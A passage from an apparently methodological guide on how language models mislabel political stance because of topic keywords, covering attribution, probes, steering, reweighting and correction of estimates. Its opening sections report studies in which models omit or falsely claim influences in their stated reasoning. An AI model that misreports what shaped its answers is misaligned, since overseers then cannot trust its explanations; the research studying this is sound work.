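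The reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of the 10,276 such cases according to one automated judge, and in 82.6% according to another method. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. It was 35.5% when the cue was a claim that the model had chosen the answer in an earlier conversation. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the cue in 74.8% of cases, far above the 39% reported in 2025, possibly because Young's cues were more explicit.

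These rates are for the reasoning a model writes before its answer. In a rougher keyword count, acknowledgments appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. Someone who sees only a short justification next to a label should expect more omissions than the headline rates suggest.

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested whether eleven frontier models' final answers credited a user's suggestion when it had influenced them, and also counted how often they credited suggestions that had not. They gave each model a question with a user's suggested answer, then asked the question four more times without the suggestion. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it was included, but at most once in the four tries without it. Nine of the models credited influential suggestions in only 1% to 31%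 of cases.

The other two credited suggestions more often, but not only when they mattered. GPT-5 mini did so in 71% of influential cases and 65% of non-influential ones, and GPT-5.5 in 55% and 23%. Zhou and colleagues combine the two rates into

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential cases credited + share of non-influential cases not credited).

Guessing scores 0.50. GPT-5 mini scores (0.71 + 0.35)/2 = 0.53, so its statements about what it relied on are barely better than guessing. GPT-5.5 scores 0.66, the highest of the eleven models.

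Training can make a model's statements about its own answers more accurate. When Zhou and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B on correct statements of this kind, its balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.86. But training only on users' suggestions made its statements about other kinds of information less accurate, so the statements of a model trained this way might still be unreliable when they concern topic keywords.

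A model asked directly whether a word influenced it may falsely say that it did. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) told models to check each question for hints and report them, and counted false reports in 68.2% of 220 trials that contained no hint. This figure is probably too high, because Mehta's program searched for words such as "hint" and "notice" and could have counted the reply "I notice no hints" as reporting a hint.

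The planted cues in these studies directly indicate an answer, whereas "climate" is an ordinary part of the speech. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) has the closest test to a keyword error. It inserted single adjectives and adverbs into classification tasks. In one example, Qwen2.5-72B had to judge whether a text about a man sweeping the ground implied that he was outdoors. Inserting "greyish" before "building" changed its answer from "neutral" (99.8%) to "entailment" (93.8%), but its explanation didn't mention "greyish".

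Siegel and colleagues also point out that a model could mention every influential word by repeating the whole text. They therefore measure whether explanations are more likely to mention words that changed the label than words that didn't. Across 75 models, the larger models in each family did better on this measure.

### The case for reading explanations anyway

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation that omits a cue may be incomplete rather than false. When Gemma-3-4B answered the same question 16 times, the chance that at least one answer mentioned a professor's suggestion was close to 90%. Sampling more answers made little difference for cues hidden in formatting. These rates are rough because only 36% of the mentions flagged by their automated judge were real, and the judge found only 31% of the real mentions.

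They also found that reasoning could carry part of a cue's influence without ever mentioning the cue. In a vote prediction, the word "climate" might lead the model to write that the speaker wants a more ambitious bill, and that sentence might then lead it to answer "For". The explanation would accurately show how the model got from that sentence to its answer, but someone looking for keyword errors would miss that "climate" had prompted the sentence.

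The best evidence that a model's explanations help predict its behavior comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 18 models answered questions about short case descriptions, such as patients who might have heart disease, and explained their answers. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case, with and without seeing that model's explanation of its first answer. The explanations eliminated 11% to 37% of prediction errors, and they helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer.

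Explanations therefore help predict what a model will do. But 5% to 15% of them, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The cases in Mayne and colleagues' study were short lists of attributes, which contain far fewer possible reasons for a model's answer than a speech does.

### Scoring the influence of each word

Word-attribution methods don't use the model's explanation at all. They estimate how much each word contributed to the output. The simplest way is to delete a word, run the model again and calculate

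score = P("for" given the text) − P("for" given the text without the word).

A positive score means the word pushed the model toward "for". If the model returns only labels, the researcher can run each version many times and use the share of "for" answers.

The word-counting classifier introduced at the beginning gives "climate" a weight of +1.5 and "cannot" a weight of −1.1. For the sentence "I cannot support this climate bill", the weights sum to 0.4, so the classifier wrongly outputs "for" with a probability of 60%.

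| Word | P("for") without it | Deletion score | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|
| climate | 25% | +35 points | +36 points |
| cannot | 82% | −22 points | −26 points |
| each other word | 60% | 0 | 0 |

The gradient score estimates the same influence without deleting anything. A gradient is how fast the output changes when the input changes slightly. For this classifier, the gradient is the word's weight times *p*(1 − *p*), or 1.5 × 0.24 = 0.36 for "climate". A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, so a common method multiplies each number by its gradient and adds up the results. This requires access to the network's internal calculations, so outsiders can do it only with open-weight models.

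As with deleting keywords from a whole speech, a score of zero doesn't rule out a word as a trigger, because related words such as "emissions" may have the same effect on the model. The researcher has to delete the word and its related words together.

A high score for "climate" is also ambiguous, because a model that reads correctly may need the word to identify the target. Suppose the question is whether the speaker supports the climate bill, and the speech is "Of today's two bills, I can support only the climate one." Without "climate", even a perfect reader couldn't tell which bill the speaker supports, so its probability of "for" would fall from 100% to about 50%, giving "climate" a score of +50 points.

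The sign of the score helps to separate the two uses. A word that identifies the target pushes the answer toward the speaker's actual stance. If the speaker says "Of today's two bills, I reject only the climate one", removing "climate" raises the perfect reader's probability of "for" from zero to about 50%, so the word's score is −50. A keyword that triggers support pushes the answer toward "for" whether the speaker supports or opposes the bill. So a researcher should look for words with positive scores in opposing speeches.

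Giving weight even to those words may be reasonable. "I have asked for climate action for ten years" is weak evidence that a speaker will support a climate bill, so a careful reader would give it a little weight before reaching the objection.

Word scores can also be used to check stated reasons, but they aren't ground truth about a model either. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trains models to name the word that an attribution method ranks highest, and calls the resulting explanations "pseudo-faithful" because nobody has access to the true ones.

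### Looking for topic and stance inside the model

With an open-weight model, a researcher can also examine the internal state, the long list of numbers that the network computes as it processes a text. A probe is a small classifier that takes this list as its input. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses a typical probe, which works like the word-counting classifier but applies its weights to the numbers in the internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) instead of to words. These weights define a direction in the space of internal states, and the probe's confidence increases the further a state lies along that direction.

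To find out whether a model represents topic and stance separately, researchers could collect equal numbers of supportive and opposing speeches on each of several topics, so that the topic doesn't predict the stance. They could then train one probe to identify the topic and another to identify the stance, and test the stance probe on topics left out of its training data. *Topic Aware Probing* (2024) similarly compares seen and unseen topics to separate topic information from other information. If a stance probe trained on climate and fisheries works on those topics but fails on health, it has probably learned only how people argue about those two subjects.

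The test needs controls because a powerful probe can learn the task itself from whatever word information the state contains. A probe trained on averages of word vectors, which ignore word order, would show how much the vocabulary alone reveals. No one appears to have published this test for stance and topic.

The most interesting cases would be climate speeches whose true stance is "against" but which the model labelled "for". If the stance probe outputs "against" on these speeches, the model contained information about the true stance, but that information didn't determine its answer. If the probe outputs "for", the model may have misread the speech, or the probe may have failed.

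Finding a text's topic in a model's internal state wouldn't be evidence of a keyword error, because even a model that labels stance perfectly would probably represent the topic. *Revisiting Topic-Guided Language Models* (2023) reports that a linear model recovered 62% of the variation in news articles' topics from the internal state of an LSTM, an older kind of network, trained only to predict words. Representing the topic makes that task easier.

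*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) makes the same distinction for planted cues. Decoding from the internal state which answer a cue named doesn't show that the cue changed the model's answer. Showing that requires running the question with and without the cue. One can also alter the internal state along a direction and see whether the output changes. According to *AdaptiveK* (2025), researchers have identified directions for topic, political ideology and sentiment, and altering the sentiment direction changed the tone of a model's output.

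Internal signals can still predict a model's behavior well. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin that applied probes to a model before it had written any reasoning. The probes predicted whether the model would use planted hints, and they did so as well as a language model that read the full reasoning.

A broader test, *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), had less encouraging results. It collected unexpected behaviors and edited the prompts to find their causes. In one case that resembles a keyword error, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers when the function's inputs were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b".

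Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict which edits would change a behavior. Its predictions were no better with three tools that translate internal states into readable descriptions than with the conversation alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behavior. But for the one tool that Karvonen and colleagues checked, the descriptions linked the two causally for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior.

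### Turning a signal into a test

A researcher can use all of these signals to decide which words to test:

1. In half of the debates, collect explanations and word scores for both right and wrong predictions on opposing speeches.
2. List the topic words that the model cites as reasons more often when it is wrong, and those with positive scores.
3. Add the obvious keywords for each topic even if no signal points to them.
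4. Test the listed words with paired rewrites on the other half.

The rewrites can also be used to check the model's explanations. In the invented experiment with 100 opposing speeches, the model wrongly labelled 30 of the originals "For". Removing the keywords corrected 22 of these errors and left 8. Suppose the model's explanations had cited the keywords in 15 of the 22 cases and 6 of the 8. They would attribute 21 of the 30 errors to keywords, close to the true 22. But they would cite the keywords slightly more often when removing them made no difference (75%) than when it corrected the error (68%), for a balanced accuracy of 0.47. The explanations would therefore be useless for identifying which errors the keywords had caused.

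## Reducing reliance on topic words

When topic words change a model's labels, a researcher can rewrite the instructions in an afternoon. Changing the information supplied with each text takes more work, and training a model takes the most. Any of these remedies may simply make the model answer "against" more often, which looks like progress if the researcher checks only opposing texts.

Researchers can test a remedy on paired rewrites, which are versions of the same speech with and without the keywords. In the invented experiment, the model wrongly labelled 30 of 100 opposing speeches "For" when they contained the keywords and 10 when they didn't. It correctly labelled 96 of 100 supportive speeches with keywords. A remedy works if it reduces the 30 errors toward 10 without much reducing the 96 correct labels. Researchers should run this check on speeches they didn't use to choose the remedy.

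### Changing the instructions

The instructions should name the exact proposal and say what it would do, because a speaker can be for climate action and against a climate bill. The evidence for this is indirect. Adding the text of the motion made a trained classifier more accurate on British speeches, but no one appears to have tested whether doing so reduces keyword errors in models that are given instructions. Including the proposal's title may also put the keyword into every prompt.

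The model can also copy the sentence that states the speaker's position before it gives a label. Language models write their answers one piece at a time, so the label depends on the copied sentence as well as on the speech. If the model copies "I have asked for climate action in this chamber for ten years", a reader can see that the sentence is about the cause and not the bill. A simple program can confirm that the sentence occurs in the speech. This remedy also seems to be untested for keyword errors. A model that is already likely to answer "for" might pick a sentence that fits that label.

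A model that is allowed to answer "cannot determine" doesn't have to guess. Wang and Song allowed this answer throughout their audit of memory shortcuts, so the audit doesn't show how much the option helped. It does show that other parts of the prompt can make a model less likely to give that answer. Telling GPT-5.6 Luna to work as fast as possible raised its rate of unsupported occupation labels by 3 points, and threats and rewards raised it more.

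Weaker models may choose such an option too often. *Two Wrongs, No Right* tested four prompts on 280 tweets about abortion, of which 67.5% opposed it, 16.4% supported it and 16.1% had neither label. The table gives the percentage of tweets that each model labelled "against". All three models have about 7 billion parameters.

| Prompt | Mistral | Qwen2.5 | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 43.9% | 43.9% | 27.9% |
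| Step-by-step reasoning | 53.9% | 40.7% | 29.6% |
| Safety wording | 37.1% | 46.1% | 25.0% |
| "Labelling function" wording | 38.2% | 47.1% | 28.2% |

The safety wording described the model as deeply committed to safety, fairness and avoiding harm. The "labelling function" wording told it to act as a deterministic program without opinions. Every estimate was too low, and no prompt was much better than the neutral one for all three models. Step-by-step reasoning moved Mistral closer to the truth by 10 points but moved Qwen further from it by 3 points.

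Most of the missing opposition was labeled "none", so these aren't keyword-triggered predictions of support. They do show how much the wording matters, since a researcher using Mistral could have reported 37% or 54% opposition from the same tweets, depending on which reasonable-looking prompt they chose.

A prompt can produce the correct total and still mislabel many texts. On a separate task, Zephyr labelled 43.0% of 500 tweets as hate speech, which matched the true share. But it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others, and these errors cancelled out at 68 in each direction. With step-by-step reasoning, it missed only 20.2% of the hateful tweets, and its total rose to 47.0%. Those figures imply that errors fell from 136 to about 107, even though the total was less accurate.

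Telling a model to avoid a particular bias has had little effect. In 2024, Li and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to judge stance from the text and ignore their own attitude to the target. On the SemEval tweets, the index of target bias fell only from 22.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5 and from 17.6 to 16.4 for Llama 2. A similar instruction about sentiment lowered GPT-3.5's sentiment index from 27.1 to 23.8 but raised Llama 2's from 17.8 to 19.2. Both indices have the weaknesses described earlier, and current models follow instructions much better, so these results are weak evidence of how such an instruction would work now.

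### Adding context

Giving the model a summary of the bill as context helps it work out what the speaker's criticism means. Information about the speaker may help too, but it lets the model predict the label without using the speech.

Yang and colleagues added the speaker's political group to the EuroParlVote prompt. These are GPT-4o's results, with the change in the number of correct predictions worked out from the size of each group:

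| Political group | Without group | With group | Change in correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 75.19% | 77.44% | +3 of 133 |
| Greens/EFA | 66.21% | 67.59% | +2 of 145 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 88.09% | 87.66% | −1 of 235 |
| Renew | 88.49% | 89.93% | +2 of 139 |
| European People's Party | 82.99% | 82.65% | −1 of 294 |
| ECR | 83.78% | 86.94% | +7 of 222 |
| ID | 86.07% | 88.57% | +7 of 280 |

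The net gain is 19 correct predictions out of 1,448, or 1.3 percentage points. The gain was only two correct predictions for the Greens, the group GPT-4o had predicted least accurately. LLaMA-3.2 became less accurate on four of the seven groups, including ECR, where its accuracy fell from 53.60% to 50.45%.

Even a larger gain wouldn't show that the model interpreted the speeches better. Suppose a Green member attacks a climate bill as too weak, and the model outputs "For" because of the word "climate". If the prompt says that the speaker is a Green, the model might still output "For", but because Greens usually support climate bills. That prediction would be harder to question because it would match how most of the group votes. Measuring accuracy separately for members who voted against their group would show whether this happens. If adding the group to the prompt raises accuracy on loyal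 members and lowers it on rebels, the model is relying on group membership instead of topic words. Yang and colleagues don't report this comparison.

A party name can also change how well a model's labels match people's. In the experiment by Vallejo Vera and Driggers, GPT-4o's agreement with human coders (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.68 when the statements named the Social Democrats and 0.37 when the same statements named the far-right Freedom Party.

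*Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse* (Sucu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains from context. The study used old posts from the website politics.com, whose users had declared their political affiliation. A language model read 70% of each user's posts and wrote a profile of the user. Seven models then labelled 200 other posts as left or right, with and without the author's profile. The profiles raised accuracy by 17.5 to 38.5 percentage points. The best model, Grok-2, improved from 35.5% to 74.0%.

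The scores without profiles were below 50%, probably because the models could also answer "unknown", which always counted as wrong. Some of the gain may therefore come from the models answering "unknown" less often. More importantly, each profile has a field for the user's political leaning, which the model can copy. Sucu and colleagues don't report a run with the profile alone, so it isn't clear how much the post contributed.

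Copying would be reasonable for their task, because the correct label was the author's affiliation. It would be a mistake if the task were to label the position of a single post, since a Republican who attacks a Republican tax bill would still have a right-wing profile. The profile may also reintroduce the influence of topic words, because the most successful method of choosing posts for it in a follow-up experiment gave extra weight to words such as "abortion", "gun" and "immigration".

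### Hiding names and keywords

Removing information about the speaker is often safer than adding it. Wang and Song separately tried replacing people's names with a placeholder and adding a one-sentence reminder that the person in the text only shares a name with a celebrity. Each remedy reduced GPT-5.6 Luna's unsupported labels for occupation, age and country to zero.

On texts that showed a person's gender through pronouns, the reminder lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on gender from 85.9% to 77.7%, partly because the model declined to answer more often. Masking the names raised that accuracy to 100%. The reminder would also be false in a parliamentary dataset, where the speaker really is the well-known politician. A researcher would instead need an instruction like "Label only what this speech says, whatever you know about the speaker", which Wang and Song didn't test.

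Masking can remove information that the model needs. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026), a study of posts by three Spanish party leaders, hides the leaders' names but keeps those of many other politicians, because replacing them would have removed the content of many posts. Using one placeholder for everybody also makes different people indistinguishable. If a speaker supports Smith's amendment and rejects Jones's, the masked text reads as if the speaker supports and rejects the same person's amendment. *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), which concerns evasive answers by politicians, describes a version of masking that avoids this by giving each person a numbered placeholder.

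Researchers can mask topic keywords, for example by replacing "climate change" with "this problem", and label each text twice, with and without the keywords. Wang and Song used this check for names and kept the masked answer whenever the two differed. GPT-5.6 Luna's two answers differed on 12.5% of items, and the check raised its accuracy from 96.5% to 99.9%. It also doubled the number of requests to the model. Keywords will probably be harder to mask than names, because many other words also reveal a topic.

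### Correcting answers inside the model

Researchers can steer an open-weight model, which means changing how it arrives at an answer without retraining it. The usual method adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal state, which pushes every answer in the same direction. This method requires pairs of texts that differ only in their topic words.

*Trajectory-Guided Steering* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) proposes a method that needs no such pairs and doesn't require the researcher to know what the shortcut is. They tested it mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, using the task of identifying which of 16 diseases were present in hospital discharge summaries. Changing one word that indicated the patient's gender changed up to 53.5% of the model's answers for a disease, although gender was irrelevant to the diagnosis.

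Their method estimates how strongly the model prefers "yes" or "no" at each of its layers, then compares an early layer with the last one:

- If both layers prefer the same answer and the preference has grown clearly stronger, the method pushes the model toward that answer.
- If both prefer "yes" but the preference has grown little, it pushes the model toward "no".
- In all other cases, it leaves the answer alone.

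This corrected 17.7% of the model's errors and made 1.3% of its correct answers wrong. Because most answers were already correct, the reported totals imply about 390 answers corrected and 190 made wrong, a net gain of roughly 1.2 percentage points in accuracy. The effect on the shortcut was larger, as changing the gender word now changed 38.0% of the answers about hypertension, down from 53.5%.

The alternatives did worse than the new method. Two instructions to be clinical or objective made more correct answers wrong than they fixed. Step-by-step reasoning fixed 35.7% of the errors but made 47.5% of the correct answers wrong, though the scoring also counted replies without a usable label as wrong. Two ordinary steering methods had net gains of 3 and 19 answers, compared with 146 for the new method on the same documents.

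Sakib and colleagues also tried correcting every answer instead of only selected ones. This raised the share of correct "yes" answers that became wrong from 0.1% to 6.4%. Stance labelling would need the same caution, since pushing every climate speech toward "against" would make the labels on the supportive majority less accurate. Nobody appears to have tested the method on stance. Its two settings also have to be tuned on labelled texts, so it still requires some human work.

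### Training on rewritten texts

Ordinary training on more examples may or may not help. In Chatterjee's study of news articles, training GPT-4o-mini on human ratings largely removed its exaggerated response to sentiment about Trump. But when Yang and colleagues trained LLaMA-3.2 on 5,000 speeches to predict the speaker's gender, the model became more likely to answer "male". Its accuracy rose from 60.0% to 60.7%, while its F1 for women fell from 37 to 20.

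Li and colleagues designed a method called FACTUAL to reduce the bias. The large model stays unchanged and gives a label with its reasoning. A much smaller model, RoBERTa, then reads the text, the label and the reasoning, and outputs a corrected label. RoBERTa is trained on labelled texts and on rewrites by GPT-3.5, which help it learn which differences should affect the label. Some rewrites change the wording and sentiment but keep the stance and its label, while others reverse the stance and so change the label.

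These are the results for GPT-3.5 on the SemEval tweets, scored as in the original competition:

| Method | Targets in the training data | Targets missing from it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 with worked examples | 73.32 | 71.54 |
| Small model trained without rewrites | 70.39 | 61.39 |
| Small model trained with rewrites (FACTUAL) | 76.16 | 72.52 |

Without the rewrites, the small model made GPT-3.5's labels worse, especially on new targets, probably because it had learned patterns in the training tweets. With the rewrites, it improved the score by about 3 points on familiar targets and 1 point on new ones, and the index of target bias on familiar targets fell from 13.5 to 7.7.

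When climate change was the missing target, FACTUAL lowered the score from 75.20 to 71.00, which the average does not show. The drop may be partly chance because there are very few opposing climate tweets, but it is still a reason to check the correction separately on each topic.

The score on familiar targets fell to 71.71 without the reversed texts and to 74.08 without the reworded ones. The reversed texts are also riskier to generate automatically, because a failed reversal trains the small model on a wrong label. People should check a sample of them before training.

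### Balancing the training data

Reweighting changes how much each training text counts, so that the keyword no longer predicts the label. To give all four groups in the invented collection of 1,000 speeches the same total weight of 250, the researcher multiplies each speech's influence by 250 divided by the size of its group:

| | Stance: for | Stance: against |
|---|---|---|
| "Climate" present | 0.42 (600 speeches) | 2.5 (100 speeches) |
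| "Climate" absent | 2.5 (100 speeches) | 1.25 (200 speeches) |

Previously, the first training step raised the weight of "climate" by 250 units. Now it raises the weight by 0.5 × 250 and lowers it by 0.5 × 250, so the weight doesn't change. If the 20 speeches containing "reject" all mention climate, the change to the weight of "reject" grows from −10 to −25.

The method depends heavily on the smallest group. If it contained 5 speeches instead of 100, each would count 50 times, and one wrong label could badly skew the classifier. The classifier also learns from data in which support and opposition are equally common, so it may predict "against" too often in a parliament where most speeches are supportive.

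Ravuru and Srivastava used balanced groups to repair classifiers after their UNMASK program had found the shortcuts. They tested the repairs on online comments in 16 groups, covering toxic and harmless comments about each of eight identities, and measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. The most successful repair retrained only the network's last layer on balanced groups. This raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 58.97% to 71.84% and RoBERTa's from 55.66% to 72.12%. BERT's average accuracy fell from 92.59% to 90.99%.

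Earlier researchers reached 70.1% with the same kind of repair, using identity labels provided by people. UNMASK did not need these labels because it used lines of code to sort the comments into groups. For stance, this sorting would work for particular keywords but not for a whole topic.

No repair was best on both main tasks, natural language inference and online comments. Retraining the last layer did little for natural language inference. The best method for that task trains a small model on only the shortcuts, then trains the main model to learn what the small one can't predict. It raised BERT's accuracy by 12.58 points, to 64.99%, on a test in which shared words are misleading. On the online comments, the same method reached a worst-group accuracy of only 64.66%. A researcher working on stance therefore can't choose a repair based on its results on another task.

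### Training on collections that differ

Invariant risk minimization trains a classifier to work equally well across several collections of texts. It doesn't need a list of shortcuts, but the link between a shortcut and the label must differ between the collections.

Suppose 95% of the speeches that mention climate are supportive in one parliament and 70% in another. A classifier that used only this word should give those speeches log-odds of support of 2.9 in the first parliament and 0.85 in the second, so no single weight for the word is right for both. A phrase like "I reject this bill" can have the same weight in both parliaments because it indicates opposition equally well in each.

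The training procedure turns this into a penalty. It minimizes

Σₑ [*R*ₑ + λ(d*R*ₑ/d*w*)²],

where *R*ₑ is the classifier's average error in collection *e*, and *w* is a number that multiplies all of its scores and equals 1. If making every score larger or smaller would reduce the error in one collection, the derivative isn't zero and the classifier pays a penalty. The setting λ determines how large it is.

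Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested this method on three collections of reviews, news articles and film plots. In most experiments, they added artificial shortcuts that agreed with the label more often in one half of the training data than in the other, then reversed the shortcuts in the test data. The method was 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points more accurate than ordinary training on the reversed data, but 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate on data like the training set.

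Natural collections may not differ in the way the method needs. Grunenwald and colleagues cite earlier work on natural language inference in which the method helped little when the collections were ordinary text genres, but helped more when researchers had built them to differ in a known bias. For stance, it would make sense to choose parliaments or periods in which climate bills had very different levels of support. Splitting one collection at random would not help, because the shortcut would be equally reliable in both halves.

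One of their experiments resembles the climate case because the shortcut already had a meaning for the model. They added the names of two actors to film reviews, Morgan Freeman mostly to positive ones and Adam Sandler mostly to negative ones. These are the accuracies on new reviews:

| Training | Original review | Name agrees with the label | Name contradicts the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 87.0% | 57.4% |
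| Invariant, with a large penalty | 71.6% | 72.6% | 67.1% |

The large penalty made the classifier much less sensitive to the names but also less accurate on reviews without them. A smaller penalty avoided most of this loss of accuracy but reduced the sensitivity less. Grunenwald and colleagues trained only the last layer of a small network, so their results may not apply to a large model trained in full.

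### When the topic word is informative

Removing a shortcut can lower overall accuracy even when the removal works perfectly. The invented experiment shows why. The 100 supportive and 100 opposing speeches contained 34 errors with keywords and 20 without, so masking seems to help. But supportive speeches outnumber opposing ones by six to one among the 700 that mention climate. If the error rates stay the same, masking has this effect:

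| | With keywords | Keywords masked |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 600 supportive speeches | 24 | 60 |
| Errors on 100 opposing speeches | 30 | 10 |
| All errors | 54 | 70 |
| Speeches labelled "against" | 94 | 150 |

Whether to keep the keywords depends on which error does more harm. A researcher who wants the highest accuracy on this collection should keep them. One who studies dissent would prefer to find 90 of the 100 opponents rather than 70, even though the list would also include 60 supporters.

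Ravuru and Srivastava found a similar trade-off in the online comments. With one repair method, using groups from UNMASK instead of groups based on single words made BERT more accurate on harmless comments but less accurate on toxic ones, for all eight identities. The researchers think the classifier had stopped treating the identities as signs of toxicity. That protects people who mention their own identity but lets more abuse through.

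Balancing by words that express the label itself may achieve nothing. When Ravuru and Srivastava tried it on film reviews, accuracy hardly changed, going from 92.07% to 91.85%.

### When to use the labels

The decision requires a hand-labelled sample. *Two Wrongs, No Right* recommends at least 50 to 100 texts, with enough from each class, before labelling a whole collection. A sample that size is enough to detect an error as large as Mistral's on abortion, but detecting a modest keyword effect takes hundreds of opposing texts.

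Researchers can use the labels as they are if the model is about as accurate on opposing texts that contain the keywords as on equally clear ones that don't, and if its remaining errors are too few to change the study's conclusion. Both conditions should hold for each topic and political group that the study compares.

**Correct the estimates** if the study needs only totals or percentages. With the keywords masked, the model labels 150 of the 700 climate speeches "against" and 550 "for". Suppose people read 100 speeches from each set and find that 60 of the "against" labels are right and 2 of the "for" labels are wrong. The estimated number of opposing speeches is then

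150 × 0.60 + 550 × 0.02 = 101,

very close to the true 100. The second term is the less certain one. Two errors in 100 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.6% to 7%, or 3 to 39 missed opponents, so it is worth reading more of the "for" labels. The correction applies only to the collection that the sample came from, and it doesn't repair any individual label.

**Human review** is worthwhile if individual labels matter, as in content moderation or a study of particular dissenters. People can check the texts for which the model answers "cannot determine", copies a sentence that isn't about the proposal, or changes its label when the keywords are removed. In the invented experiment, the label changed for 24% of opposing speeches. If it also changed for 8% of supportive ones, people would have to read 72 of the 700 climate speeches. If they labeled those correctly, the number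 of errors would fall from 54 to 26. The model gets the remaining 26 wrong with or without the keywords, so only checking a random sample of the speeches with unchanged labels would reveal such errors.
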